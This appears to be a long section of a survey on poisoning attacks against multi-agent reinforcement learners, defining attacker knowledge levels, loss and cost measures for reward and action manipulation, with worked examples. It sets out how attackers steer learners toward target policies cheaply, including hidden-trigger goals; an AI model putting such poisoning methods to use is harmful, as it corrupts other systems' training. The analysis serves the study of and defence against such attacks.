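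Deep-learning papers mostly use "white-box", "gray-box" and "black-box" to describe what the attacker knows about the neural network. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025), a white-box attacker has the policy's weights and architecture, and a black-box attacker has neither. The paper's survey of earlier attacks therefore lists Liu and Lai (2023) as black-box, while also listing their attacker as knowing the environment. Both entries are correct under these definitions, because none of Liu and Lai's attackers ever sees a policy's parameters.

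Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) tried to standardize these terms in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the machine-learning system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings that govern training). A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge and may be able to query the model. A gray-box attacker falls anywhere in between, and might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the model but not its training data.

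These definitions concern the learning system and do not mention an environment, so they fit a man-in-the-middle attacker poorly. Taken literally, they make all three of Liu and Lai's attackers gray-box. None of the three knows the agents' algorithm, so they are not white-box. All three see every state, action and reward, which is the agents' entire training data and far more than the query access of a black-box attacker. Zhang and colleagues' attacker is white-box under either scheme.

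Anyone comparing two "black-box" results has to check whether each attacker has a target policy, because an attacker without one has another learning problem to solve.

### Known games with unknown learners, and borrowed targets

The designer in Ma and colleagues' work and the white-box attacker in Liu and Lai's both know the game but not the learners. Sun and colleagues' scheme has no term for this combination, and Liu and Lai's has none for the opposite one, in which the attacker can inspect the learner but doesn't know the environment.

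An attacker who knows the game can calculate exactly by what margin the target policy is best in the post-attack game. To predict how soon the agents will adopt that policy, the attacker also needs a figure for their regret. In the cooperate-or-defect game, the limit of 10,000 cooperations in a million rounds under the zeroing rule was calculated from a regret of 1,000. An attacker who knows only that regret is sublinear can guarantee only that the share of cooperation tends to zero. If the agents aren't no-regret learners, which is a real possibility when episodes are long, the guarantee doesn't hold even for an attacker who knows the game perfectly.

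The gray-box attacker's target policy can itself take white-box knowledge to compute. In one of Liu and Lai's experiments, three recycling robots, each with two energy levels and two possible actions, play for six steps. This gives 8 states, 8 joint actions and $8^{48}$, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$, deterministic joint policies. One attack goal is to maximise the first robot's reward, and Liu and Lai give the gray-box attacker the policy that does so. Solving Bellman's equations finds this policy easily, but doing so requires the transition probabilities, which a white-box attacker knows.

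The black-box attacker in Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' 2026 experiments also has to estimate the environment, yet its target policy comes from someone who could train in that environment and change its rewards. The researchers found it too complex to write target policies by hand, so they trained them in copies of each environment with altered rewards, then discarded the copies. In one copy, a simulated two-legged robot earned reward for running backwards, and in another, a pendulum earned it for staying at 90 degrees instead of upright.

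An attacker can specify some target behaviours without knowing the environment. For example, a seller who wants a shopping platform to recommend a certain product can describe that behaviour without knowing anything about the market. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a five-state corridor has a goal at its right-hand end, and the attacker wants the agent to walk left into the wall whenever it is at the left-most state. Gray-box assumptions are reasonable when the attacker cares about the behaviour itself, but when it cares about consequences such as profit or damage, assuming it already has a target policy skips much of the problem it has to solve.

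### Are white-box attackers worth studying?

Liu and Lai conceded in 2021 that an attacker will often be unable to know the environment exactly. Sun and colleagues go further, noting that an attacker could in principle learn an environment by interacting with it, but that this could be prohibitively expensive in a setting such as market making. Xu and colleagues add that learning algorithms are often private, and that even the agent may not know the environment's dynamics. This last point seems the strongest to me, since agents learn by trial and error largely because nobody has specified those dynamics.

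Unlike most attackers, the owner of an untrusted simulator can realistically have white-box knowledge, because the simulator contains the transition rule and the rewards.

Rakhsha and colleagues argue that forecasts that assume a fully informed attacker might be too pessimistic about security. Their example is a seller who posts fake purchases and reviews with little idea of how the market or the ranking algorithm works. Their own results weaken this argument, since the cost of their black-box attack is not much higher than that of the best white-box attack they know of. Rangi and colleagues put its total cost against $L$ learners of $T$ steps each at order $T \log L + L\sqrt{T}$, compared with $L\sqrt{T}$ if the attacker knows the environment. For 1,000 learners of a million steps each, ignoring constants, that is about 8 million compared with 1 million, out of a billion steps. The attack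 needs a long sequence of learners because it uses the first few to explore.

The best reason to study white-box attackers is to prove what attackers cannot do. A white-box attacker can copy anything a less informed attacker does, so if an attack is impossible with full knowledge, it is also impossible for any attacker with less knowledge and the same powers of interference. This is why Liu and Lai prove the limits of changing only actions or only rewards for white-box attackers. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues' safety threshold for the size of reward changes also holds against attackers who know less than the one they study.

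Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give an exact test for whether an environment can be attacked, but it requires white-box knowledge. In simulated control tasks, the test predicted the outcome in 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the task and the measure of success, even though it was applied to learned approximations of the environments. A failed black-box attack proves much less. When their black-box procedure reports that an environment is not attackable, they conclude only that this particular construction failed on the available data.

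White-box attacks also serve as templates for black-box ones. In Liu and Lai's 2021 paper, the white-box attacker replaces unwanted actions with the worst available one, and the black-box attacker does nearly the same after estimating which action is worst. Rakhsha and colleagues start from an exact formula for the smallest reward changes that work in a known environment. Their black-box attacker looks for changes that would work in every environment consistent with its data.

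Defenders have another reason to assume a well-informed attacker. NIST notes that researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them against weak attackers, and stronger attacks then broke them. One team got past 13 existing defences by tailoring its attacks to each. Those cases involve altered inputs to trained models, not poisoned learning, but Xu and colleagues warn that tests against weak attacks can also give a false sense of security when the attack targets training.

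An attacker's plausibility depends on what it can read during the attack as well as what it knows beforehand. Andam and colleagues treat reading the agents' observations as the weakest requirement, reading both observations and actions as a stronger one, and having the policy's weights as the strongest. By this measure, even Liu and Lai's black-box attacker has a lot of access, since it reads every agent's actions and rewards. Andam and colleagues attack trained teams by slightly changing what the agents observe. In several of their 22 tasks, an attacker who could read only observations did as well as or better than one who also saw actions and trained an imitation of the agents. As few as 1,000 steps of observations could be enough.

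The criticism that attacks are unrealistic applies to the white-box algorithms in Liu and Lai's 2023 paper, because they rely on quantities that only someone who knows the game can compute. It does not apply to the impossibility results or to the paper's most widely applicable attack, a gray-box attack that changes both actions and rewards. That attack succeeds in games where a white-box attacker who can change only actions or only rewards fails, so in this model controlling both helps the attacker more than knowing the game.

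## Scoring success by deviations from the target policy or by the attacker's regret

An attack's success depends on what the attacker wanted, so Liu and Lai define one loss for attackers with a target policy and another for attackers with a reward function. They call an attack successful if its loss grows more slowly than the total number of steps $T$.

The target-policy loss, Loss1, is a count:

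$$\mathrm{Loss1}(K,H) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left(a^k_{i,h} \neq \pi^\dagger_{i,h}(s^k_h)\right).$$

Here $a^k_{i,h}$ is the action agent $i$ chose at step $h$ of episode $k$, $s^k_h$ is the state at that step, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The sum increases by 1 each time an agent chooses an action other than the one the target policy assigns it. In the experiment with three recycling robots and six steps, one episode can add from 0 to 18. All deviations count equally, regardless of which agent made them or what they led to.

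The regret loss, Loss2, is a shortfall in the attacker's own score:

$$\mathrm{Loss2}(K,H) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[V^{\pi^*}_{\dagger,1}(s^k_1) - V^{\pi^k}_{\dagger,1}(s^k_1)\right].$$

$V^{\pi}_{\dagger,1}(s)$ is the attacker's expected total of $R_\dagger$ over an episode that starts in state $s$ if the agents follow $\pi$. The joint policy $\pi^*$ maximizes this total, and the agents deploy $\pi^k$ in episode $k$. Since $R_\dagger$ lies between 0 and 1, an episode adds at most $H$ to the regret, however many agents there are. Liu and Lai also suggest setting $R_\dagger$ to the sum of several agents' rewards. That sum can exceed 1, so the attacker would have to divide it by the number of agents to keep $R_\dagger$ between 0 and 1.

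### A worked example

Suppose the agents play the cooperate-or-defect game for 1,000 rounds under attack, and the target is mutual defection. Both agents defect in 880 rounds and exactly one cooperates in the other 120, so Loss1 is 120.

For Loss2, let $R_\dagger$ again be 1 minus agent 1's reward, so the attacker gets 0.9 when both agents defect. When only one agent cooperates, whichever one it is, the attacker gets 0.5, which is 0.4 less. Over 120 such rounds, Loss2 is 48.

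If both agents had instead cooperated in 60 rounds and defected in the rest, Loss1 would again be 120, because each of those 60 rounds contains two deviations. Loss2 would be 54, because the attacker's regret is the full 0.9 in each round of mutual cooperation.

These figures treat the agents' policies as deterministic in each round. When agents randomise, Loss1 depends on the actions they draw, while Loss2 depends only on the probabilities. If each agent cooperated with probability 0.1 in all 1,000 rounds, Loss1 would vary around 200 and Loss2 would be exactly 81.

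### How the losses are related

Liu and Lai state without proof that Loss2 is at most $H$ times Loss1. This holds in expectation if the target policy is the attacker's best policy $\pi^*$, and the reason is short. Take one episode and run it twice in the original game from the same initial state, once with the agents following $\pi^*$ and once with $\pi^k$, using the same random draws. The two runs coincide until some agent first departs from $\pi^*$. If nobody does, the attacker's two scores are equal. If somebody does, they differ by at most $H$, because each of the $H$ steps scores between 0 and 1. Writing $N_k$ for the number of departures in the episode,

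$$V^{\pi^*}_{\dagger,1}(s^k_1) - V^{\pi^k}_{\dagger,1}(s^k_1) \le H \cdot \Pr(N_k \ge 1) \le H \cdot \mathbb{E}[N_k],$$

and adding up the episodes gives the inequality.

The argument relies on an unstated condition, that the attacker leaves the target joint actions alone. Loss1 counts departures in the game as attacked, while Loss2 evaluates the agents' policies in the original game. Under this condition, the two games are identical up to the first departure, so the probability of a departure is the same in both. If the attacker tampers with target actions, the inequality can fail. Suppose the agents follow the target policy at step 1. In the original game, this leads to a state where they would depart from it, but the attacker sends them to a state where they don't. Loss1 then stays at zero while Loss2 grows with every episode.

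The factor $H$ appears because one deviation can reduce the attacker's reward at every step of an episode. If a wrong first action leads to a state where the attacker gets no reward for the rest of a 20-step episode, it can add 20 to the attacker's regret.

Loss2 does not bound Loss1 in general. For example, if an attacker scores 1 whenever agent 1 defects and 0 otherwise, mutual defection is one of its best outcomes and can serve as the target. If agent 1 then always defects and agent 2 always cooperates, Loss1 is 1,000 after 1,000 rounds and Loss2 is 0. Making the best policy unique does not help much. With a weight of 0.999 on agent 1's defection and 0.001 on agent 2's, Loss2 rises only to 1. To bound Loss1 by a multiple of Loss2, each deviation must reduce the attacker's average reward by at least some fixed amount. When $R_\dagger$ is 1 minus agent 1's reward, that reduction is at least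 0.4, so Loss1 is at most 2.5 times Loss2.

An attack with sublinear Loss1 therefore has sublinear Loss2 if the target is the attacker's best policy and the attacker does not interfere when the agents follow it. Low Loss2 does not show that the agents learned any particular policy.

### Three regrets

"Regret" now refers to three quantities, which can differ widely over the same 1,000 rounds. Suppose the attacker used the rule that sets a cooperator's reward to zero, and each agent was the only cooperator in 60 rounds.

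| Regret of | Best alternative | Alternative earns | Actual play earns | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, in the true game | Always cooperate | 530 | 148 | 382 |
| Agent 1, in the post-attack game | Always defect | 124 | 118 | 6 |
| The attacker, under $R_\dagger$ | Both agents always defect | 900 | 852 | 48 |

When the agents have fully learned to defect, agent 1's regret in the true game grows by 0.4 every round. Its regret in the post-attack game, which is the regret the learner's guarantee covers, barely grows. For this reason, Ma and colleagues define their players' regret with the altered payoffs. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) does the same for a mediator who pays players to move to a better equilibrium, and counts the payments as part of each player's earnings. An agent can thus learn very well by the only measure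 available to it while losing most of what it could earn in the true game.

The attacker's regret, Loss2, compares the agents' policies with $\pi^*$, replacing all of them at once, whereas a learner's regret changes one agent's policy and holds the others fixed. Loss2 can't be negative, because no policy beats $\pi^*$ under $R_\dagger$, but a learner's regret can be, since an agent that changes its policy at the right moments may beat every fixed one.

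Widmer, Huang and He (2025), in *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*, use a close relative of Loss2 for mean-field games, which model a very large population of interchangeable agents by its distribution of states and actions. A mediator assigns a utility to each distribution, and the "steering gap" adds up how far each round's utility falls short of the best achievable if all agents shared one policy. The utility need not be a sum of rewards for individual actions, so it could, for example, favour an even spread of drivers over several roads. Because the mediator changes the incentives during play, Widmer and colleagues must also assume that the learners have low regret over every stretch of rounds, not only over the whole run. A learner with low total regret might respond too slowly to a late change.

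### Chosen actions and executed actions

Both losses measure what the agents choose, which may differ from what the environment executes. Loss1 uses $a^k_{i,h}$, the action before the attacker can change it, and Loss2 uses the value of the agents' policy in the original game.

Of the three attack rules introduced earlier, swap sends the environment the opposite of each choice, zero sets a cooperator's reward to zero, and replace-and-zero does that and also changes the cooperation to defection. Suppose the agents make the same 1,000 pairs of choices under each rule, and exactly one agent cooperates in 120 of them.

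| | Swap | Zero | Replace and zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss1 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Loss2 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Attacker's score from executed actions (at most 900) | 60 | 852 | 900 |
| Each agent's reward before any change (at most 1,000) | 940 | 148 | 100 |

Under the swap, the actions that reach the environment are mostly mutual cooperation, so an attacker who wanted agent 1 to do badly gets almost nothing. Yet the attacker looks close to its goal when judged by the losses.

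Replace-and-zero produces the opposite error. The environment receives mutual defection from the first round, so the attacker gets its full score before the agents have learned anything, yet both losses still increase whenever an agent deviates from the target policy.

It still makes sense to score choices, because an attacker could replace every unwanted action forever without teaching the agents anything, and a score based on executed actions would count this as complete success. Scoring choices measures whether the agents have learned the behaviour, which is also what lets the attacker stop interfering. But if the attacker cares about damage in the environment, neither loss is enough by itself, and the executed actions need their own score.

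This matters most for the black-box attacker, who receives a reward $r_\dagger$ for the executed joint action. Once the attacker has replaced an action, the rewards it collects no longer measure how the agents' own policies would score. While it searches for a target, it replaces the agents' actions with exploratory ones and sets every agent's reward to 1, so that the agents have no reason to prefer any action. Liu and Lai count the maximum loss of $H$ for each of these episodes, even if the executed actions score well.

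### Which loss fits which attacker

Loss1 suits the gray-box attacker, who has a target policy, and Loss2 suits the black-box attacker, who starts without one. A white-box attacker can use either.

The black-box attacker does settle on a target eventually, and could count deviations from it. That count would reward a bad search, since an attacker who picked a useless policy and taught it perfectly would have a loss of zero. Loss2 separates into two parts:

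$$V^{\pi^*}_{\dagger,1} - V^{\pi^k}_{\dagger,1} = \left(V^{\pi^*}_{\dagger,1} - V^{\pi^\dagger}_{\dagger,1}\right) + \left(V^{\pi^\dagger}_{\dagger,1} - V^{\pi^k}_{\dagger,1}\right).$$

The first part is the loss from choosing an imperfect target, and the second is the loss from the agents not following it. The first part recurs in every episode, however well the attacker teaches the agents to follow the target. A black-box attacker therefore has to search longer for a good target when it expects the agents to learn for more episodes, or its loss grows linearly with the number of episodes.

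### Other definitions of success

Ma and colleagues count rounds instead of individual deviations. Their designer succeeds if the players choose the target joint action in all but $o(T)$ rounds. If $n$ rounds miss the target, Loss1 lies between $n$ and $mn$, because each such round contains between one and $m$ deviations. For a fixed number of agents, the same attacks therefore succeed under both criteria in the long run.

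In the volunteer's dilemma, each player would rather let someone else volunteer, but Ma and colleagues' designer wants all three players to volunteer. The players chose the target in 60% of rounds in runs of 10,000 rounds and in 98% in runs of 10 million. The designer succeeds under this kind of criterion because the share of missed rounds fell twentyfold, even though their number rose from about 4,000 to about 200,000.

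Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues count the episodes in which the learner deviates from $\pi^\dagger$. In their definition, an environment is attackable if, for any no-regret learner, some attack of sublinear cost makes the learner follow $\pi^\dagger$ in all but $o(T)$ of $T$ episodes. Only deviations in states that $\pi^\dagger$ itself can reach matter. For fixed $m$ and $H$, this criterion again agrees with Loss1 in the limit, although Loss1 also counts mistakes in states the agents reach by straying from the target. Those extra mistakes occur only in episodes that already contain a deviation, and each such episode adds between 1 and $mH$ to Loss1. With three robots and six steps, the two counts can therefore differ by a factor of 18 at any finite time.

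Zhang, Farina and colleagues measure success only by outcomes. Their "directness gap" sums the absolute differences between the average distribution over the ways a game can end and the distribution under the target equilibrium. In the worked example, where the target is mutual defection, 88% of rounds end that way and 12% end otherwise, so the gap is 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24. What players do at points the target equilibrium never reaches does not affect the gap.

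Success can also be judged by the post-attack game instead of the agents' behaviour. Liu and Lai require that the target policy be the only Nash equilibrium of that game, and that no policy that avoids the target joint action everywhere be even an $\epsilon$-approximate CCE. A white-box attacker can check this before the first episode, but this does not determine how soon the agents will comply, which depends on the margin. Under the zeroing rule, mutual defection is the only equilibrium and cooperating lowers an agent's reward by at least 0.1, so in an $\epsilon$-approximate CCE each agent cooperates with probability at most $10\epsilon$. Agents in a 0.01-approximate CCE may still cooperate 10% of the time.

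Finally, one can measure the harm to the victims. Xu and colleagues score an attack by the true value of the policy the agent ends up with. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies an attacker who perturbs what trained agents observe. The agents' behaviour has a safety cost separate from their rewards, and the paper measures damage by the expected discounted total of that cost.

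The agents' lost reward is a poor general test of an attack's success because an attacker's goal may not hurt anyone. In another of Ma and colleagues' games, two farmers share a pasture, and in equilibrium each grazes 12 sheep and earns about 29.4. The designer succeeds in steering both to 10 sheep, where each is better off, earning about 31.6.

The next table applies several criteria to three possible records of 1,000 rounds in the cooperate-or-defect game. In the first, each agent is the lone cooperator in 60 rounds. In the second, both cooperate in 60 rounds. In the third, agent 1 always defects and agent 2 always cooperates. The attacker changes only rewards, so the environment executes the actions the agents choose.

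| | Lone cooperators | Joint cooperation | Agent 2 never learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss1 | 120 | 120 | 1,000 |
| Rounds off the target joint action | 120 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Loss2 if the attacker wants agent 1 to earn little | 48 | 54 | 400 |
| Loss2 if the attacker only wants agent 1 to defect | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Reward agent 1 loses compared with mutual cooperation | 852 | 846 | 500 |

The third record is a complete failure by the first two measures, but a complete success for an attacker who only wants agent 1 to defect.

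### Rare states

Suppose some state comes up at the last step of one episode in 10,000, whatever the agents do, and two agents always act wrongly in it. Over a million episodes, this adds about 200 to Loss1 and at most 100 to Loss2. A learner's exploration can easily add more, so the failure would not be visible in a plot of either loss. The attack still fails in the limit, because the loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes. If the attacker cares mainly about the rare state, as with a hidden trigger, it is better to make $R_\dagger$ positive only there and compare Loss2 with its largest possible value instead of with $T$.

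Criteria based on a policy's total value are harder to meet in rarely visited states. Rakhsha and colleagues require the target policy to be $\varepsilon$-robust optimal, meaning it beats every other policy by at least $\varepsilon$ in expected return. A policy that deviates in only one state loses the penalty in that state multiplied by $\mu$, the share of time spent there, with later steps discounted. For this loss to reach $\varepsilon$, the reward change in their formula has to include a term $\varepsilon/\mu$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the term is 0.02 if $\mu$ is a half and 10 if $\mu$ is a thousandth. A change of 10 is far more than an attacker could make if rewards must stay between 0 and 1.

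In the extreme case, the target policy never reaches some states. Agents can do anything in those states without changing the value of a policy that follows the target everywhere else, so the target cannot be the unique equilibrium. Liu and Lai avoid this in their uniqueness results by assuming that the target policy can reach every state at every step.

### Ties and near misses

Suppose an attacker scores 1 if exactly one of the two agents cooperates and 0 otherwise. Two joint actions are then equally good for the attacker, but Loss1 requires choosing one as the target. If the target is that agent 1 cooperates and agent 2 defects, a round with the roles reversed adds 2 to Loss1, even though the attacker scores 1. Mutual defection adds only 1, even though the attacker scores 0. Loss2 correctly ranks the round with reversed roles as better for the attacker than mutual defection.

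Requiring a unique equilibrium also forces a choice between the two clashes, but here the strictness is justified, because if both were equilibria of the post-attack game, the agents might fail to coordinate on either. For example, if each agent tossed a coin, they would clash only half the time.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues let the attacker list acceptable actions for each state instead of choosing a single target policy. This works only if all the resulting policies can reach the same states. Otherwise, the learner may prefer an acceptable first action that leads to a state where the attacker can't control the learner, and the attacker then has to test the candidate policies one at a time.

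When actions are continuous, as in robot control, Loss1 counts near misses as deviations. An agent that draws its motor force from a continuous distribution almost never hits the target force exactly, so Loss1 would count nearly every step as a deviation even if the robot's movement looked identical. Xu and colleagues instead use a distance between actions that runs from 0 to 1. For discrete actions, it is 1 whenever two actions differ, which matches the count in Loss1. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the average distance between the agent's actions and the target actions at each stage of training. Under its most effective attack, the distance falls quickly and stays low for a long time. Under two simpler attacks, it soon starts to rise again and sometimes ends up larger than with no attack. A cumulative total of 120 deviations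 doesn't show whether they came at the start of a run, which suggests that the agents have learned the target, or at the end, which suggests that they are abandoning it.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also plot the distance between the weights of the victim's neural network and those of the target policy's network. A distance of zero means the two policies are the same, but at any other distance the victim may still behave as the attacker wants, because networks with different weights can compute the same function. Comparing the policies' actions directly is therefore a safer way to tell that an attack has failed.

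## Scoring effort by cumulative manipulation cost

An attacker can keep both losses low while rewriting every signal in the channel, so Liu and Lai score effort separately. Their attack cost, $\mathrm{Cost}(K,H)$, adds up the interference over all agents, steps and episodes. For agent $i$ at step $h$ of episode $k$, the interference is

$$\left|\tilde r^k_{i,h} - r^k_{i,h}\right| + \mathbb{1}\left(\tilde a^k_{i,h} \neq a^k_{i,h}\right).$$

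The indicator is 1 if the attacker replaced agent $i$'s action and 0 otherwise. The other term is the absolute difference between the reward the environment produced and the reward the agent received. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, each agent adds at most 2 to the cost per step, so the total cost over $T$ steps is at most $2mT$.

In the 1,000 rounds of the cooperate-or-defect game that gave a Loss1 of 120, both agents defected in 880 rounds and exactly one agent cooperated in the other 120. If the attacker uses the replace-and-zero rule, it changes the cooperating agent's action to "defect", which costs 1. The environment then gives each agent a reward of 0.1 for mutual defection, and the attacker lowers the cooperating agent's reward to 0, which costs another 0.1. The attacker leaves the other agent's action and reward alone because that agent chose the target action. Each deviation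 therefore costs 1.1, for a total of 132.

For the same choices, the zero rule costs 60 because the attacker lowers a lone cooperator's reward from 0.5 to 0 and changes no actions. The swap costs 2,000 because the attacker replaces both actions in every round.

### Success and efficiency

Liu and Lai call an attack successful if its loss is $o(T)$, and "efficient and successful" if its cost is also $o(T)$. The swap is successful by Loss1 but not efficient, since its cost is always $2T$ in this game. An attacker who does nothing has no cost but does not succeed.

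These definitions limit how fast the totals grow, but not how large they get. If each agent's regret is 1,000 after a million rounds, the replace-and-zero rule costs at most 22,000, compared with 2 million for the swap, but the total keeps growing if the agents' regret does. When Ma and colleagues tested their designer on the volunteer's dilemma, its cost per round fell from 0.98 in runs of 10,000 rounds to 0.05 in runs of 10 million, while the total rose from about 9,800 to about 500,000.

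Ideally, an attacker would minimise both loss and cost, or minimise one subject to a limit on the other. Liu and Lai consider these problems too hard to solve exactly and instead look for attacks that keep both loss and cost sublinear.

### Why attackers leave compliant agents alone

Suppose a successful attacker follows a fixed rule, with an average manipulation cost of $c$ whenever the agents play the target joint action. The agents play it in all but $o(T)$ steps, so the total cost is at least $c\,(T - o(T))$, which is linear in $T$ unless $c$ is zero. An efficient attacker with a fixed rule therefore can't interfere with the target joint action in any state that the agents keep visiting.

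This restraint also makes a successful attack efficient. If the attacker interferes only when some agent deviates from the target, the number of attacked steps is at most Loss1. Each attacked step costs at most $2m$, so the total cost is at most $2m$ times Loss1. For any fixed number of agents, a sublinear loss therefore implies a sublinear cost.

As a result, attackers lower the rewards for deviating instead of raising the rewards for the target behavior. In the cooperate-or-defect game, an attacker could make mutual defection an equilibrium by raising its reward from 0.1 to 0.6, because an agent that switched to cooperating would get only 0.5. But this would cost 1 per round for as long as the agents kept defecting. Setting cooperators' rewards to zero also makes mutual defection an equilibrium, and it costs nothing in rounds where all agents defect.

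The restraint limits the attacker, because the target policy keeps its true rewards, however poor they are. The impossibility results of Rangi and colleagues depend on this, as do Liu and Lai's proofs of what attackers can't achieve by changing only actions or only rewards.

An attacker whose rule changes over time can keep the total cost sublinear even when the target payoffs lie at the edge of the allowed range. Ma and colleagues' designer does this by altering those payoffs by an amount that shrinks over time. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, their bound on the cost grows like $T^{3/4}$ at best, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ when the target payoffs can stay unchanged. Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 instead of 1,000 over a million rounds.

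They tested this on rock-paper-scissors, aiming to make one player always play rock and the other always play paper. In one setting, the cost per round fell from 1.7 in runs of 10,000 rounds to 0.40 in runs of 10 million. Even in the longest runs, the players missed the target in 12% of rounds.

### Choices inside the formula

Liu and Lai's formula gives a changed action the same weight as the largest possible change in a reward. This weight can affect which of two attacks has the lower cost. If a changed action cost $w$ instead of 1, replace-and-zero would cost $120w + 12$ in the worked example and the zero rule would still cost 60, so replace-and-zero would have the lower cost for $w$ below 0.4. Whether an attack is efficient in the long run is the same for any fixed positive weight. The formula also ignores how much the replacement differs from the original action, so changing a car's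 braking force slightly costs as much as changing it from nothing to full.

Other measures rank the three rules differently. The table shows several of them for the same 1,000 rounds, assuming that each agent is the only cooperator in 60 rounds and that every reward equals its mean.

| | Swap | Zero | Replace and zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Lai's cost | 2,000 | 60 | 132 |
| Changed actions | 2,000 | 0 | 120 |
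| Changed rewards | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Total change in rewards | 0 | 60 | 12 |
| Largest change in one reward | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Rounds with any interference | 1,000 | 120 | 120 |
| Change to the whole reward table, added up over rounds | 3,600 | 3,000 | 3,800 |

Rangi and colleagues separately report the number of changed actions, the number of changed rewards and the total change in rewards. Noisy rewards can alter the number of changes without much effect on their total size. Suppose mutual defection gives each agent a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Under replace-and-zero, the reward is already 0 about nine times out of ten, so the attacker changes about 12 rewards by 1 each. If the reward were always 0.1, the attacker would change 120 rewards by 0.1 each, for the same total of about 12.

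Ma and colleagues discuss two ways to measure a designer's cost, and the last row of the table reflects this choice. The cost can depend on every entry of the payoff table that differs from the original, or only on the entry for the actions the players chose. They use the second measure, so a threat adds no cost if nobody triggers it. Their redesigned prisoner's dilemma changes the two players' payoffs by a total of 5 in each of the two cells where one prisoner betrays the other. The cost would be 10 per round if every entry counted, but it was 0.03 per round in runs of 10 million rounds, counting only the chosen actions.

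Under whole-table accounting, a fixed redesign is never efficient because it costs the same every round. Counting costs only for the chosen actions suits a man-in-the-middle attacker, who alters only the messages that pass through. Whole-table accounting may suit a government better, since it has to announce and defend an entire tax schedule, including penalties that nobody ends up paying.

The choice of norm, the rule for combining several changes into one number, matters less when the changes are across agents than when they are over time. If an attacker lowers two agents' rewards by 0.5 in the same round, the sum of the changes is 1, the Euclidean norm is 0.71 and the maximum is 0.5. For $m$ agents, these measures differ by a factor of at most $m$, so the choice can't turn sublinear growth in cumulative cost into linear growth.

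The choice of norm over time can change how fast an attack's measured cost grows. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) lists several measures from earlier work on learners that resist corrupted rewards. Suppose an attacker changes 1,000 rewards by 1 each over $T$ = 1,000,000 rounds. The sum of the changes is 1,000, the square root of the product of $T$ and the sum of squared changes is about 32,000, and $T$ times the largest change is 1,000,000. If the number of changes grows like $\sqrt{T}$, these measures grow like $\sqrt{T}$, $T^{3/4}$ and $T$, so the attack's cost is linear in $T$ only under the last one.

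The choice of norm makes no difference in one case studied by Rakhsha and colleagues, who look for the smallest reward changes that make an agent adopt a target policy in a known environment, without changing the rewards of the target actions. Their solution makes the smallest possible change for every state and action at once, so it is optimal under any of the usual norms.

### Budgets in other work

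Rakhsha and colleagues combine effort and failure in a single score. At each step, they take the absolute change in the reward, add a penalty $\lambda$ if the learner deviates from the target policy, and average the result over all steps and learners. Under the zero rule, the worked example would give a total of $60 + 120\lambda$ before averaging. If the attacker did nothing and both agents always cooperated, the total would be $2{,}000\lambda$, so the attack is worthwhile only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.03. For a fixed positive $\lambda$ and a fixed number of learners, the average tends to zero exactly when the total reward change and the number of deviations both grow sublinearly with the number of steps. A score that tends to zero therefore matches Liu and Lai's notion of an efficient and successful attack, but a high score could mean either that the attacker changed the rewards too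 much or that the learners deviated too often.

In deep reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues limit how many steps the attacker can corrupt and how much it can change any one step, and ask how bad a policy the agent then learns. Their experiments also limit the total change per episode. An attack that changes rewards by 0.5 in 1% of steps would look small under these limits, with a total change of 5,000 over a million steps. It would not be efficient by Liu and Lai's definition, because its cost is always 0.5% of $T$. For an agent that trains for a fixed number of steps, the share of corrupted steps is probably more useful than how the cost grows with $T$.

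*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* limits the number of agents the attacker compromises and the size of each perturbation to their observations. It does not add up the perturbations over time, since the attacker perturbs trained agents for as long as they run. The paper proves an upper bound on the increase in safety cost that grows with the square of the number of compromised agents but linearly with the perturbation size. By contrast, Liu and Lai's formula gives the same cost to changing 100 actions by one agent and changing one action by each of 100 agents, although the second attack requires access to 100 channels.

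The effect of an attack can also depend on whose signals the attacker changes, which a single sum over all agents doesn't show. *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2024) measures corruption separately for each player. For strategies, it adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities a player's algorithm prescribed and those the player actually used. Changing certain cooperation into certain defection counts as 2, because one probability falls by 1 and the other rises by 1. For observed payoffs, it adds up the largest error in each round, so ten wrong entries count no more than one if the largest error is the same. With the paper's algorithms, a player's regret in a two-player zero-sum game grows in proportion to its own deviations, but only with the square root of its opponent's. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a total deviation of 100 adds about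 100 to a player's regret if the player deviates, and about 10 if its opponent does.

### When the attacker sees the action first

Researchers studying robust learners usually measure interference by a corruption level $C$, the total change to the rewards. The meaning of $C$ depends on when the adversary moves. In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018), the learner picks a probability distribution over its options, and the adversary fixes the corrupted rewards before the learner draws an option. Liu and Lai's attacker, in contrast, sees the joint action before changing anything.

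Liu and colleagues show that the order of moves is equivalent to a choice of cost measure. If the adversary moves before the learner draws its action, the cost is the largest change the adversary plans for any action, whereas if it moves afterwards, only the change to the chosen action counts. In the worked example under the zero rule, the total for agent 1 is 30 when only the chosen action counts and 530 when the largest change counts. The second total is higher because the attacker is prepared to set the reward for cooperation to zero even when agent 1 defects.

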